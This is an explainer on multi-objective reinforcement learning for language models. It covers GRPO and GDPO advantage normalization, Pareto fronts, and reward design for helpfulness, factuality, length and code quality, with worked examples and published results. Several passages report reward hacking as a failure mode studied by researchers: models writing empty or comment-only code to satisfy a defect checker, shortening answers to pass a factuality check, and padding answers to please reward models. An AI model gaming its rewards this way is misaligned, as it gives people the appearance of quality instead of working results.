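# Training one language model on several reward objectives at once

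## What it means to train one model on several rewards

Reinforcement learning is the stage of language-model training in which the model writes its own responses, a program or another model gives each one a score, called the reward, and an optimizer adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually want more than one quality from a model, so they often write a separate reward for each goal and train on all of them in the same run. Because all the goals share one set of parameters, a change that raises one score can lower another. The way developers scale, weight and mix the rewards determines which goals the finished model meets.

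A coding assistant might be trained to be helpful, factual, concise and able to write working code. Suppose a user asks it how to remove duplicates from a Python list while keeping the order. The bare line `list(dict.fromkeys(items))` works and is very short, so it scores well for working code and concision. It scores poorly for helpfulness because a beginner will not see why it works, or learn that it raises an error if the list contains other lists. Two paragraphs of explanation would fix that, but they would make the answer less concise and add statements that could be false.

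Researchers call the model being trained the policy, because they treat it as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. A rollout is one response sampled from the policy during training. For an agent that runs commands or searches the web, the rollout is the whole sequence of actions. An objective is a quality that the training should improve, and each objective has its own reward.

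Some rewards are simple checks. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a compiler that runs generated programs against test cases, and a rule that compares the final answer to a maths problem with the known solution. These are verifiable rewards. Nobody can write such a check for helpfulness, so developers train a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a number. Its training data are typically pairs of responses, with a judgement by a person or another AI of which is better. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, give the standard loss for one pair:

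loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the preferred response, y⁻ the other response, and σ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Training lowers the loss by pushing the preferred response's score above the other's. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so a reward model's output has no natural zero and need not lie between 0 and 1. This makes it awkward to add to a test result, which does lie between 0 and 1.

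A policy that trains too long against a reward model drifts towards responses that score well and read badly. The usual brake is a KL penalty. KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, commonly the copy from which training started. With the penalty, the quantity to maximize is the average over prompts and rollouts of

r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

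where π is the policy, π_ref the reference model, and β the strength of the brake. Developers set it very differently. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), an earlier DeepSeek report on mathematical reasoning, used a β of 0.04, while *DeepSeek-R1* used 0.001 and also replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. In a run with several goals there may be no single right value: *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) found that different kinds of task benefit from different strengths, and that mathematics can do better with a weak penalty or none.

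### How GRPO turns scores into updates

Many of the runs discussed here use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), usually needs a second network, about as large as the model being trained, to predict how well a response will score. This prediction is the baseline, and training reinforces responses that score above it. GRPO doesn't need the second network because it computes the baseline from the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

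1. Draw a batch of prompts and sample a group of G rollouts for each. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64, *DeepSeek-R1* groups of 16.
2. Score every rollout, which gives the rewards r₁, …, r_G for that prompt.
3. Convert each reward into an advantage, meaning how much better the rollout scored than its group:

   Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

4. Assign Aᵢ to every token (word or piece of a word) in rollout i.
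5. Update the parameters. For each token, let ρ be its new probability divided by its probability when the rollout was sampled. The optimizer raises the average of min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A), minus β times the KL divergence. The clip takes away the gain from moving a token's probability far in one update.
6. Sample fresh rollouts from the updated policy and start again.

This formula keeps the KL term separate from the advantage, whereas the PPO recipe subtracts it from the reward. The comparison within the group therefore depends only on the rewards.

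Suppose the assistant writes four programs for one prompt, and the only reward is 1 for passing the tests and 0 for failing. Programs A and C pass, and B and D fail. The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so A and C receive an advantage of +1 and B and D receive −1. Training then makes every token in A more likely, including any that had nothing to do with its success. If all four programs had passed, every reward would equal the mean, so every advantage would be 0 and the prompt would provide no training signal.

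Implementations differ slightly, which changes these numbers. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper on GRPO with several rewards, uses the sample standard deviation in its worked examples, which would give ±0.87 here. *DeepSeek-V3.2* subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which gives ±0.5.

### Several rewards on one response, and several domains in one run

Papers use the same terms for two different setups. In one, several rewards score the same response. In the other, different prompts have different rewards, and all the rewards are used to update the same parameters.

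One response can receive several rewards. For example, each of the four programs could get a second reward, which is 1 if the response stays under a length limit and 0 if it runs over. The simplest way to use both rewards is to add them and put the total into the GRPO formula.

| Rollout | Tests | Length | Advantage from tests alone | Total | Advantage from total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: works, too long | 1 | 0 | +1 | 1 | 0 |
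| B: broken, short | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| C: works, short | 1 | 1 | +1 | 2 | +1.41 |
| D: broken, too long | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1.41 |

Program A works, and training on the tests alone would have reinforced it. With the length reward added, it gets an advantage of zero, the same as the broken program B. Doubling the weight of the test reward changes the totals to 2, 1, 3 and 0, which gives A an advantage of +0.45 and B an advantage of −0.45. The rewards are thus combined into a single number before the optimizer uses them. Liu and colleagues show that normalizing the total also hides distinctions between rollouts, and their variant GDPO normalizes each reward separately before combining them.

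Many published training runs add rewards together in this way. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first model in the *DeepSeek-R1* report, was trained on an accuracy reward and a format reward with equal weight. That model mixed English and Chinese, so for DeepSeek-R1 the developers added a language-consistency reward, which is the share of words in the model's reasoning that belong to the target language. They found in an ablation that this reward slightly lowered performance, but they kept it because it makes the output easier for people to read. In their coding experiments, Liu and colleagues gave each response separate rewards for passing tests, staying within a length limit and avoiding bugs.

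The other arrangement trains the model on several domains, which are families of prompts with their own rewards, such as mathematics, code or chat. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two open models, describes a run in which each sample goes to the verifier or reward model for its own environment, with 16 rollouts per sample and a batch size of 8,192. GRPO compares rollouts only within one prompt's group, so chat scores and maths scores are never averaged together. The optimizer then combines the gradients from the whole batch into one update to the shared parameters, so training that helps with code can also change how the model writes a chat reply. When training on one objective or domain makes the model worse at another, the effect is called interference.

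The amount of interference between rewards seems to vary a good deal from run to run. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), about a model for a company's internal requests, reports that joint GRPO across domains consistently made instruction following worse in preliminary experiments. The model followed strict constraints less reliably as it improved on the other rewards. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) trained a small Qwen model on five domains and found little interference, and mathematics, code and science helped one another.

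The two arrangements also call for different remedies. Multiply the length reward in the table by ten, and length will decide nearly every advantage in the group. Multiply every reward in the maths domain by ten, and under the standard GRPO formula nothing happens, because the mean and the standard deviation grow tenfold too. To give mathematics more influence, a developer would have to do something else, such as adding maths prompts or choosing ones on which some rollouts succeed and others fail. (Without the division by the standard deviation, as in *DeepSeek-V3.2*, the scale of a domain's reward matters again.)

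Large runs often combine both arrangements, which is probably why descriptions don't clearly separate them. In its single reinforcement learning stage, *DeepSeek-V3.2* applies an outcome reward, a length penalty and a language-consistency reward to responses to reasoning and agent prompts. Responses to general prompts are scored by a generative reward model, a language model that writes out its judgement, with a separate rubric for each prompt. *DeepSeek-R1* gives its total reward as the sum of a reasoning reward, a general reward and a language reward. This sum makes sense only as a description of the whole batch, because rules score the responses to reasoning prompts, while each general prompt belongs to either a helpfulness set or a safety set and uses that set's reward model.

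### Comparing models that strike different balances

Advantages compare single responses, so to compare whole models, developers average each reward over a set of test prompts. Each model is then a point with one coordinate per objective. Suppose three versions of the coding assistant have these average scores for helpfulness and concision, each out of 1: P (0.8, 0.3), Q (0.6, 0.6) and S (0.3, 0.8).

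*A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models* (Paunova, 2025) says that one model Pareto-dominates another if it scores at least as high on every objective and strictly higher on at least one. A fourth version T at (0.5, 0.5) scores lower than Q on both objectives, so nobody who cares only about these two scores has a reason to choose it. None of P, Q and S dominates another. The Pareto front is the set of outcomes that nothing dominates, where improving on one objective means doing worse on another. The true front is defined over every model that training could have produced, so P, Q and S, the best of the models actually trained, form only an empirical front.

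The front does not say which of its points to pick. For that, most methods use a weighted sum, also called linear scalarization: multiply each objective's score by a chosen weight and add the results. The weights are non-negative and by convention sum to 1. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, write the training objective as

J = w₁·R₁ + w₂·R₂ + … + w_d·R_d − f(π)

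where each R is the average reward on one objective and f is a penalty for moving away from the reference model, commonly the KL term from above. The appeal is practical. Several rewards become one number again, and any single-reward algorithm can maximize it.

Leaving the penalty aside, a weight of 0.5 on each goal gives P a total of 0.55, Q 0.60 and S 0.55, so Q wins. P wins if the weight on helpfulness is above 0.6, and S wins if it is below 0.4. Moving that weight from 0.55 to 0.65 therefore replaces Q with P, a quite different model, while moving it from 0.65 to 0.90 changes nothing. Actual training has more than three possible outcomes, but a milder form of the problem remains. Kim and colleagues warn that a user who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness may set weights of 0.75 and 0.25 and get a model that behaves differently from what they intended. Lee, Cho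 and Park (2026) note in *Which Preferences to Train On?* that a model that truly maximizes a sum with all weights positive lies on the Pareto front, but that the converse fails because some points on a front may not be reachable with any weights.

Hypervolume condenses a whole set of models into one figure. It is the volume of objective space that the set dominates, measured from a fixed reference point. With two objectives it is an area. From the origin, P covers a rectangle of 0.8 by 0.3, Q one of 0.6 by 0.6 and S one of 0.3 by 0.8. The rectangles overlap, so the way to avoid counting any area twice is to cut their union into vertical strips:

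- from 0 to 0.3 on the helpfulness axis, S sets the height: 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24
- from 0.3 to 0.6, Q does: 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18
- from 0.6 to 0.8, P does: 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06

The hypervolume is 0.48. Without Q it would fall to 0.39, and adding T would leave it unchanged, since Q already covers everything T covers. The figure depends heavily on the reference point. With the reference point at (0.3, 0.3), the same three models have a hypervolume of 0.09, all of it due to Q.

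### From one reward to many

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) began with a single reward. In the recipe that Zhou and colleagues attribute to Christiano and colleagues (2017) and later work, developers fit one reward model to the judgements of all their labellers and train one policy against it. This serves people well as long as their preferences agree. By 2023 several groups had split the feedback into dimensions such as helpfulness and harmlessness, trained a reward model for each, and used the weighted sum of the rewards in the same pipeline. This method, called multi-objective RLHF, needed a separate training run and a separate copy of the model for each choice of weights. Varying the weights in steps of 0.1 takes 11 runs for two objectives and 66 for three. Zhou and colleagues replaced the reinforcement learning step with a loss computed directly on preference data,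 and reported equal or better results with about a third of the computation. Others trained one model per objective and averaged the parameters. Later work trains preference-conditioned policies, which are single models that take the desired weights as an input.

Most large runs of 2025 and 2026 aim instead to train one model across as many domains as possible, with a single balance that its developers choose. In January 2025, *DeepSeek-R1* mixed reasoning and general prompts in its second reinforcement learning stage. It used the general prompts and preference rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training on them risked reward hacking, in which the score rises but the quality does not. In December 2025, *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) described a move from separate stages to training on all tasks simultaneously. It reported that this was more stable and less prone to reward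 hacking, but its chart shows no staged run for comparison. *DeepSeek-V3.2* merged its stages the same month, to keep later training from erasing earlier skills. Other developers trained a specialist for each domain and combined the specialists afterwards. *To Mix or To Merge* lists GLM-4.5 and MiMo-V2-Flash as examples, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) took the same approach in June 2026. It replaced the mixed stage entirely with on-policy distillation, in which the final model writes its own responses and learns to match the token probabilities of more than ten specialists. In August, *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (2026) compared joint training, distillation and parameter merging under one set-up. In October, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* combined joint training with distillation for its Super model. A joint run of 120 steps came first, specialists then branched off from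 it, and distillation brought their skills back into the checkpoint from which they started.

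## Turning each goal into a reward

In the earlier example, the four programs already had scores for tests and length. In an actual run, a developer has to write the procedure that produces each score, and the score rarely measures the goal exactly. Helpfulness, factuality, conciseness and code quality need different procedures. The one that takes the least computation only counts tokens, while the one that takes the most runs web searches to check every factual claim.

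### Helpfulness

The usual helpfulness reward is a reward model, which gives almost every response a different score but often favours long answers. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, trained small Qwen models with GRPO on open-ended questions, using different rewards. These included GRM-llama-3B, a general reward model that reads the prompt and the response, and PrefBERT, their own 150-million-parameter network, which compares the response with a reference answer and returns a number between 0 and 1. GPT-4 rated the two 3B models trained with these rewards almost equally, at 3.99 and 3.98 out of 5. However, human evaluators found that the model trained with GRM-llama-3B wrote long, verbose answers, which probably raised its GPT-4 rating. Training with a reward based on word overlap with the reference answer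 lowered the model's rating from 3.59 to 3.37.

PrefBERT takes little compute to run because it is about 20 times smaller than the general reward model. But it needs a reference answer for every training prompt, and it may score a good response too low if the response takes a different approach from the reference.

Other developers ask a judge model whether the response is better than one from the starting model, and give a reward of 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. This detects a general decline in quality but doesn't identify what is missing. A rubric, which lists criteria for one prompt, is more specific. A judge model marks each criterion as met or not. For the question about removing duplicates from a Python list, one criterion might be that the answer mentions the error on nested lists. Each prompt needs its own rubric, so developers with thousands of prompts often have a stronger model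 write the rubrics.

### Factuality

There is no single known solution to compare a long answer with, so factuality rewards usually check each claim separately. In VeriScore, a widely used tool, one language model extracts the verifiable claims, a web search collects evidence for each, and a model labels each claim as supported or not. The original version takes about two minutes per response, which is too slow for reinforcement learning. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) cut this to under five seconds by running the steps in parallel. Their checker ran on 32 H100 GPUs, as many as they used to update the policy.

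Developers can do some of this work before training starts. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes preparing a checklist of facts for each prompt in advance. Checking is also easier when the prompt comes with a source text. *KuaFu* (2026) describes a model that answers questions from compressed records of user behaviour. During training, a reward model compared each answer with the original records to check for four kinds of hallucination and score completeness. Fabrication fell from 33.5% to 4.5% of answers, while completeness stayed near 91.5%.

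Open-ended claims are harder to check reliably. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) had two people label 300 claims and compared VeriScore's labels with those both people agreed on. They matched on 84% of claims. VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so a policy loses reward for many true statements that the search failed to support. This probably favours well-documented facts over obscure ones. Claim extraction is also inconsistent, with two runs on the same response returning identical lists less than half the time.

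### Whether factuality rewards make models say less

The obvious worry is that a model will raise its precision (the share of its claims that are supported) by making fewer claims. Chen and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a reward made of three parts:

R = F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ·W

F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. The first term is precision, with 1 added to avoid dividing by zero when an answer has no claims. The second term rewards detail. W is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the starting model's answer and 0 otherwise, which is meant to keep answers relevant. An answer in the wrong format gets −1. The results below are averages over six benchmarks.

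| Terms in the reward | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate against starting model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision only | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision, detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision, relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
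| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

In this experiment the model made slightly fewer claims overall, but more of them were right. However, its answers became less relevant. When asked who Leon Wildes is, an early version replied that he is an immigration attorney and then listed correct facts about immigration law. Adding the detail reward made this worse, while the relevance reward brought the win rate back above 50%. The larger loss of detail came before reinforcement learning, when Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the most precise of ten responses to each prompt. This cut supported claims from 23.5 to 17.5.

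*From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much clearer case of models saying less. Its factuality reward was 1 if every factual sentence in the answer had support and 0 otherwise. The paper compares this reward alone with mixtures that added other rewards, on Qwen3-4B and on an 8B Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Each cell in the table gives the Qwen result first.

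| Terms in the reward | Fully supported answers | Key points covered | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.21 / 0.21 | 0.46 / 0.36 | 16.0 / 19.4 |
| Support only | 0.41 / 0.51 | 0.33 / 0.16 | 11.7 / 8.6 |
| Support, detail, relevance | 0.31 / 0.50 | 0.42 / 0.22 | 19.9 / 8.9 |
| Support, rubric | 0.26 / 0.50 | 0.48 / 0.46 | 23.0 / 17.3 |
| Support, rubric, relevance | 0.27 / 0.38 | 0.50 / 0.46 | 24.9 / 17.8 |
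| Rubric only | 0.10 / 0.15 | 0.55 / 0.53 | 36.0 / 34.5 |

The way each reward is calculated probably explains much of the difference between the two experiments. If every sentence independently has a 95% chance of being supported, a ten-sentence answer passes the all-or-nothing check 60% of the time and a twenty-sentence answer 36% of the time, so the model gets more reward on average by writing less. With one claim per sentence, the precision term used by Chen and colleagues would average about 0.86 for the shorter answer and 0.90 for the longer one.

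Rewarding the number of supported sentences along with relevance restored the number of claims on Qwen but hardly changed it on Llama. A rubric of key points that a good answer should cover worked on both. An answer earns up to 0.8 in proportion to the share of required points it covers, and up to 0.2 more for optional points once it covers all the required ones. The researchers recommend a mixture of 0.5 × support + 0.4 × rubric + 0.1 × relevance. For both models, it was the only mixture that beat the starting model on support and on both tests outside the training domain (following checklists and creative writing). Some of those gains were small, such as the rise in Qwen's checklist score from 0.126 to 0.136. The coverage column also favors the rubric rewards, since it is scored with the same kind of rubric used in training.

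Independent evidence is less encouraging. Amatya and colleagues reran the method of Chen and colleagues with a tenth of the training steps. On biographies, precision rose only from 35.8% to 36.9%, and the number of supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9, though the run was too short to refute the original result. They also trained one Llama model with each of five factuality methods, and none substantially improved on the untrained model. Their criticism of the reward itself is harder to dismiss. They found that 36% of the biographies contained true claims that did not address the prompt, and these claims raised the reward even when the relevance term was active.

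### Conciseness

A length reward takes almost no compute, because a program only has to count tokens. *DLER* (2025) gives the common form as a correctness reward plus a length term. In the simplest version, any response over a fixed token limit gets a reward of zero.

A single length limit is often useless for a mixed set of prompts. *The Halt Vector* (2026) reports a test on 3,000 stored problems with eight attempts each, some needing about 2,000 tokens and others 7,000. With a single limit, roughly 52% of the problems gave no training signal. Setting each problem's limit at the 30th percentile of the lengths of its correct answers reduced this to about 1%. In actual training, however, the plain penalty shortened the model's reasoning by 5.9%, compared with 4.5% for the best per-problem limit, although accuracy was somewhat higher with the per-problem limit (0.830 against 0.803).

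The length term can also penalize correct answers. *DRPO* (2025) gives an example with six responses, three of them correct. After a length penalty, the correct ones have rewards of 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2, and the wrong ones have 0. The group mean is 0.255, so the longest correct response falls below it. Its advantage drops from 1 to −0.17, and training makes that correct response less likely. To avoid rewarding short wrong answers, *HMPO* (2026) multiplies the length score by correctness. It uses the median length of the correct rollouts as the length budget.

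Neither safeguard prevents a correct answer from becoming too brief to be useful. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) describes a penalty that applies only when a response's length falls outside a band around the reference length. The penalty is larger for responses that are too short than for those that are too long, and it is capped at 0.25 or 0.40, depending on the domain.

Much of this work shortens the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. That saves computing time but doesn't make the answer more concise. A developer who wants concise answers should count only the tokens in the answer. Even then, a necessary warning counts the same as a repeated sentence of the same length.

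### Code quality

Unit tests are the standard reward for code. The reward is either 1 for passing every test or the share of tests passed. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends using unit tests whenever they exist. Preference rewards should serve secondary goals and, where possible, depend on whether the code works.

Tests have two main weaknesses. First, they can give no signal on hard problems. In *Beyond Execution*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion language models, which revise a whole program instead of writing it token by token. The reward for correct formatting quickly approached 1, while the test reward stayed near zero. They also tried replacing tests with a score from Pylint, which checks code for defects without running it. This raised one model's score from 53.9 to 67.1 on the easier HumanEval benchmark but only from 14.9 to 15.5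 on LiveCodeBench, and it reduced the time per rollout by 9.4%. A second model gained much less, so these results don't justify dropping tests in general.

Second, working code can still be insecure or hard to maintain. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, cites a benchmark in which attacks succeeded against about half of the correct programs. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that models would pass 60–80% of its refactoring tasks if only tests counted, but they scored much lower on rubrics that also cover maintainability and cleaning up leftover files.

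Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, therefore combined tests with static analysis:

r = α·r_quality + (1 − α)·r_function

Here r_function is the share of tests passed, and r_quality is 1 if the analyser finds no defect and 0 otherwise. Code that doesn't run gets −1. A model trained on quality alone learned to write empty programs or just comments, which contain no defects. Quality and correctness need not conflict when both are rewarded. Robeyns (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, found that adding a quality reward maintained or improved correctness and made the code shorter.

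It is less certain whether the code is better. Kadam found that only 70 of the 628 studies measured any quality other than the one they targeted. Kadam also compared techniques, at equal computing budgets, with the simple method of sampling several programs and keeping the one that ranks best. The training techniques clearly beat this method only on the number of issues that their own analysers counted.

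### Properties that matter once rewards are combined

A reward that works alone can fail in a mixture, and five properties help to predict this.

Range is the span of values the reward can take. In a plain sum, the reward with the widest range tends to dominate.

Density is how often the rollouts for one prompt differ on the reward. GRPO learns only from these differences. If a reward is 1 or 0 and each rollout succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of G rollouts contains both outcomes is 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G. With 16 rollouts, this chance is nearly 100% when p is 0.5, but only 15% when p is 0.01.

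Noise is variation in the score unrelated to quality. GRPO can magnify it because it divides by the standard deviation, which turns even small random differences within a group into advantages of ordinary size.

A reward's difficulty is how hard it is for the current policy to raise the score, and it changes during training. An easy reward, such as one for formatting, rises first and then stops providing a signal while harder rewards are still near zero.

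Correlation with the other rewards determines what the mixture really emphasizes. If helpfulness and detail both rise with length, adding them counts length twice.

The entries below are typical values, and a particular implementation can differ.

| Goal and usual reward | Range | Density | Noise | Difficulty | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness: reward model or judge | No fixed limits for a pairwise reward model; 0 or 1 for a comparison | High for a reward model, lower for a comparison | Moderate to high, with a bias towards length | The score is easy to raise, the quality less so | Rises with length and detail, so it works against conciseness |
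| Factuality: claim checking | 0 to 1 for precision; 0 or 1 for all-or-nothing | High for precision, lower for all-or-nothing | High, especially for claims the checker rejects | Limited by what the model knows | All-or-nothing scores fall as detail rises |
| Conciseness: token count | Set by the developer | Low with one limit for mixed prompts, high with a limit per prompt | None in the count | Low, since a model can always write less | Works against detail and explanation |
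| Code quality: tests and static checks | Usually 0 to 1, sometimes with −1 for code that doesn't run | Low for tests on hard problems, higher for graded static checks | Low, but tests miss many defects | High for tests, low for static checks | Working code is often insecure; empty code passes static checks |

A developer can measure most of these before training by scoring a few hundred groups of rollouts from the starting model.

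### Separate rewards or one blended score

Instead of using a separate reward for each goal, developers can use a single scorer that combines several attributes into one number. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built an early and influential example, ArmoRM, from an 8B Llama model in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. They first trained a layer to predict 19 ratings for each response, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. They then trained a small gating network that takes the prompt as input and produces a weight for each rating. The final score is the weighted sum of the ratings, so safety can count heavily for a dangerous request and very little for a maths problem.

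Most of the 19 ratings turned out to rise with verbosity, and non-negative weights can't cancel a bias that nearly all the ratings share. The researchers corrected each rating by subtracting a multiple of the verbosity rating:

rᵢ′ = rᵢ − λᵢ·r_verbose

ArmoRM corrects each rating for verbosity using a coefficient λᵢ, chosen so that the corrected rating has zero correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. The correlation may not stay at zero for responses that a policy later learns to write. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better of two responses, while an ordinary reward model of the same size scored 83.6. The researchers didn't train a policy with ArmoRM, so the result shows that it ranks responses better, but not necessarily that it trains better policies.

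Recent runs often use rubrics for the same purpose. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B with GRPO on 8,600 tasks in medicine, science, writing, role-play and instruction following. Tasks had about 13 criteria on average, and a judge model marked each criterion separately as met or not. The reward was the sum of the weights of the criteria met, divided by the sum of all positive weights. About a tenth of the criteria had negative weights, for things a response should avoid.

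Each step had 512 tasks with eight rollouts each, and the judge made about 53,000 decisions to grade them. The run took 4.3 hours per 100 steps on 128 H100 GPUs, and grading accounted for roughly a quarter of that time.

The blended reward also ranked responses poorly. The researchers compared its rankings of pairs of responses to the same prompt with those of a stronger judge, which agreed well with human annotators. The rankings matched in only 38.4% of pairs. In 27.6%, both responses had the same reward, so the comparison gave the policy no training signal. In the other 34.0%, the reward did not match the judge's ranking, and in most of these it favoured the worse response.

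Blending rewards makes such problems harder to find, because training uses only the total. The weights can also make it unclear what the reward measures. For example, *Orchard* (2026) gives a seven-part rubric for coding agents in which the quality of the fix has a weight of 0.15, and the other 0.85 is for how well the agent tested its own work.

When each goal has its own reward, developers can monitor that reward, rescale it and make it conditional on another goal. Separate rewards suit goals whose scores come from different sources, such as a test suite and a reward model. A rubric works better when one judge can assess all the attributes and their importance depends on the prompt. The coding assistant would therefore have separate rewards for tests and length, and a rubric for clarity and relevance.

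### Deciding where a goal belongs

Some goals don't need a reward, because developers can select fine-tuning examples that already meet them. Amatya and colleagues found that the stage after supervised fine-tuning changed their factuality scores very little, and they suspect that fine-tuning had already set the format and length of the answers. Filtering has side effects, though. Chen and colleagues found that selecting the most precise responses removed a quarter of the supported claims.

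For each goal, a developer can work through these questions:

1. Is it a basic requirement for another goal, such as code that runs or an answer in the right format? If so, put it inside that goal's reward as a fixed penalty. Wang, Yang and colleagues gave −0.2 to responses without the required format and skipped the call to the judge.
2. Is it a habit that should appear in every response, such as a tone or a layout? Filter the fine-tuning data first, and add a reward only if the habit doesn't last.
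3. Do rollouts from the starting model differ on it? If nearly all succeed, leave the reward out and track the goal on a test set. If nearly all fail, use easier prompts, a graded score or filtered examples until some succeed.
4. Does its importance change from prompt to prompt? Make it a criterion in a rubric.
5. Does it rank rollouts almost exactly as an existing reward does? Merge the two, since adding it mainly increases the weight of the first.
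6. Will the developer need to adjust its weight, or make it conditional on another goal? Give it its own reward.
7. Could an empty, very short or irrelevant response score well on it? Train on it only together with a reward that such a response would fail.

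## Putting several rewards on a common scale

When each goal has its own reward, a developer has to decide whether to normalize the total, as in the coding example, or each reward separately. Separate normalization puts the rewards on a comparable scale, but it also gives more influence to rare successes and random noise.

### How adding rewards loses information

Suppose the model writes two rollouts for a prompt, and each rollout can earn two rewards of 0 or 1. Its total is then 0, 1 or 2. If the totals are 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the mean and the standard deviation both double, and the advantages are again −0.71 and 0.71. (These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by the number of rollouts minus one, as do the other calculations below.)

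Liu and colleagues call this reward collapse, because different combinations of rewards end up with the same advantages. They argue that the second case should produce a stronger signal, since one rollout met both goals and the other met neither. *SAW* (2026), which proposes weights that change during training, describes the same problem.

This happens because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the differences. With two rollouts, any two different totals give advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. This part of the problem also occurs with a single graded reward, where scores of 0.49 and 0.51 give the same advantages as 0 and 1. The division is meant to give every prompt with any variation in reward about the same influence on training. Larger groups keep more information, because the relative spacing between three or more different totals is preserved, but totals of (0, 0, 1, 1)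 and (0, 0, 2, 2) still give identical advantages.

Adding the rewards also hides which goals each rollout met. In the coding example, this gave the working program A and the broken program B the same advantage. If every rollout in a group has the same total, GRPO gets no signal from that prompt, even when the rollouts met different goals.

### Normalizing each reward before adding

GDPO stands for Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization. It has three steps, where i is a rollout and k is one of n rewards:

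1. Normalize each reward within the prompt's group:

   Aₖ,ᵢ = (rₖ,ᵢ − mean(rₖ)) / std(rₖ)

2. Multiply each result by the weight of its reward and add them:

   Sᵢ = w₁A₁,ᵢ + w₂A₂,ᵢ + … + wₙAₙ,ᵢ

3. Normalize these sums over all the rollouts in the batch:

   Âᵢ = (Sᵢ − mean of S over the batch) / (std of S over the batch + ε)

The ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If all the rollouts in a group get the same score on a reward, that reward contributes nothing for that group.

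The first two steps distinguish some cases that GRPO merges. The GDPO column below leaves out the batch step and uses weights of 1.

| Totals of the two rollouts | GRPO | GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.5, 0.5 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.5, 0.5 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −1, 1 | −1.41, 1.41 |
| Equal totals | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

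The batch step only divides every sum by the same number, because the sums already average zero within each group and therefore over the batch. The division keeps the advantages from growing as developers add rewards. Before this division, four uncorrelated rewards with weights of 1 would give sums with a standard deviation of 2, and four identical rewards would give 4. Liu and colleagues found that runs without the batch step occasionally failed to converge.

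However, the step can't correct differences between prompts. In a run with several domains, a chat prompt with four uncorrelated rewards would typically have advantages twice as large as those of a maths prompt with one reward. A developer who doesn't want this would have to lower the reward weights for the chat prompts.

The weights must also be applied in the second step, because the first step cancels any weight on a raw reward. Someone who switches from a plain sum to GDPO but leaves the weights on the raw rewards would unknowingly train with equal weights.

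### What the extra scaling favours

Dividing a reward by its standard deviation is the same as multiplying its weight by 1/std. GDPO recalculates this factor for every prompt.

In the coding example, two of the four programs passed the tests and two met the length limit. The two rewards therefore have equal standard deviations, so their extra weights are equal too. Before the batch step, GDPO gives A and B an advantage of 0, C an advantage of 1.73 and D an advantage of −1.73. GRPO gives 0, 0, 1.22 and −1.22. Both methods give A and B the same advantage, so the tests still need a higher weight than the length limit with GDPO.

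When the rewards have different success rates, GDPO gives more weight to the less common outcome. Suppose a group has 16 rollouts and three rewards, each 0 or 1. Eight rollouts earn the first reward, eight earn the second and one earns the third. The third reward counts about 2.07 times as much as either of the others. A rollout that earns only the third reward gets a higher advantage than one that earns only the first two, even though its total reward is 1 rather than 2.

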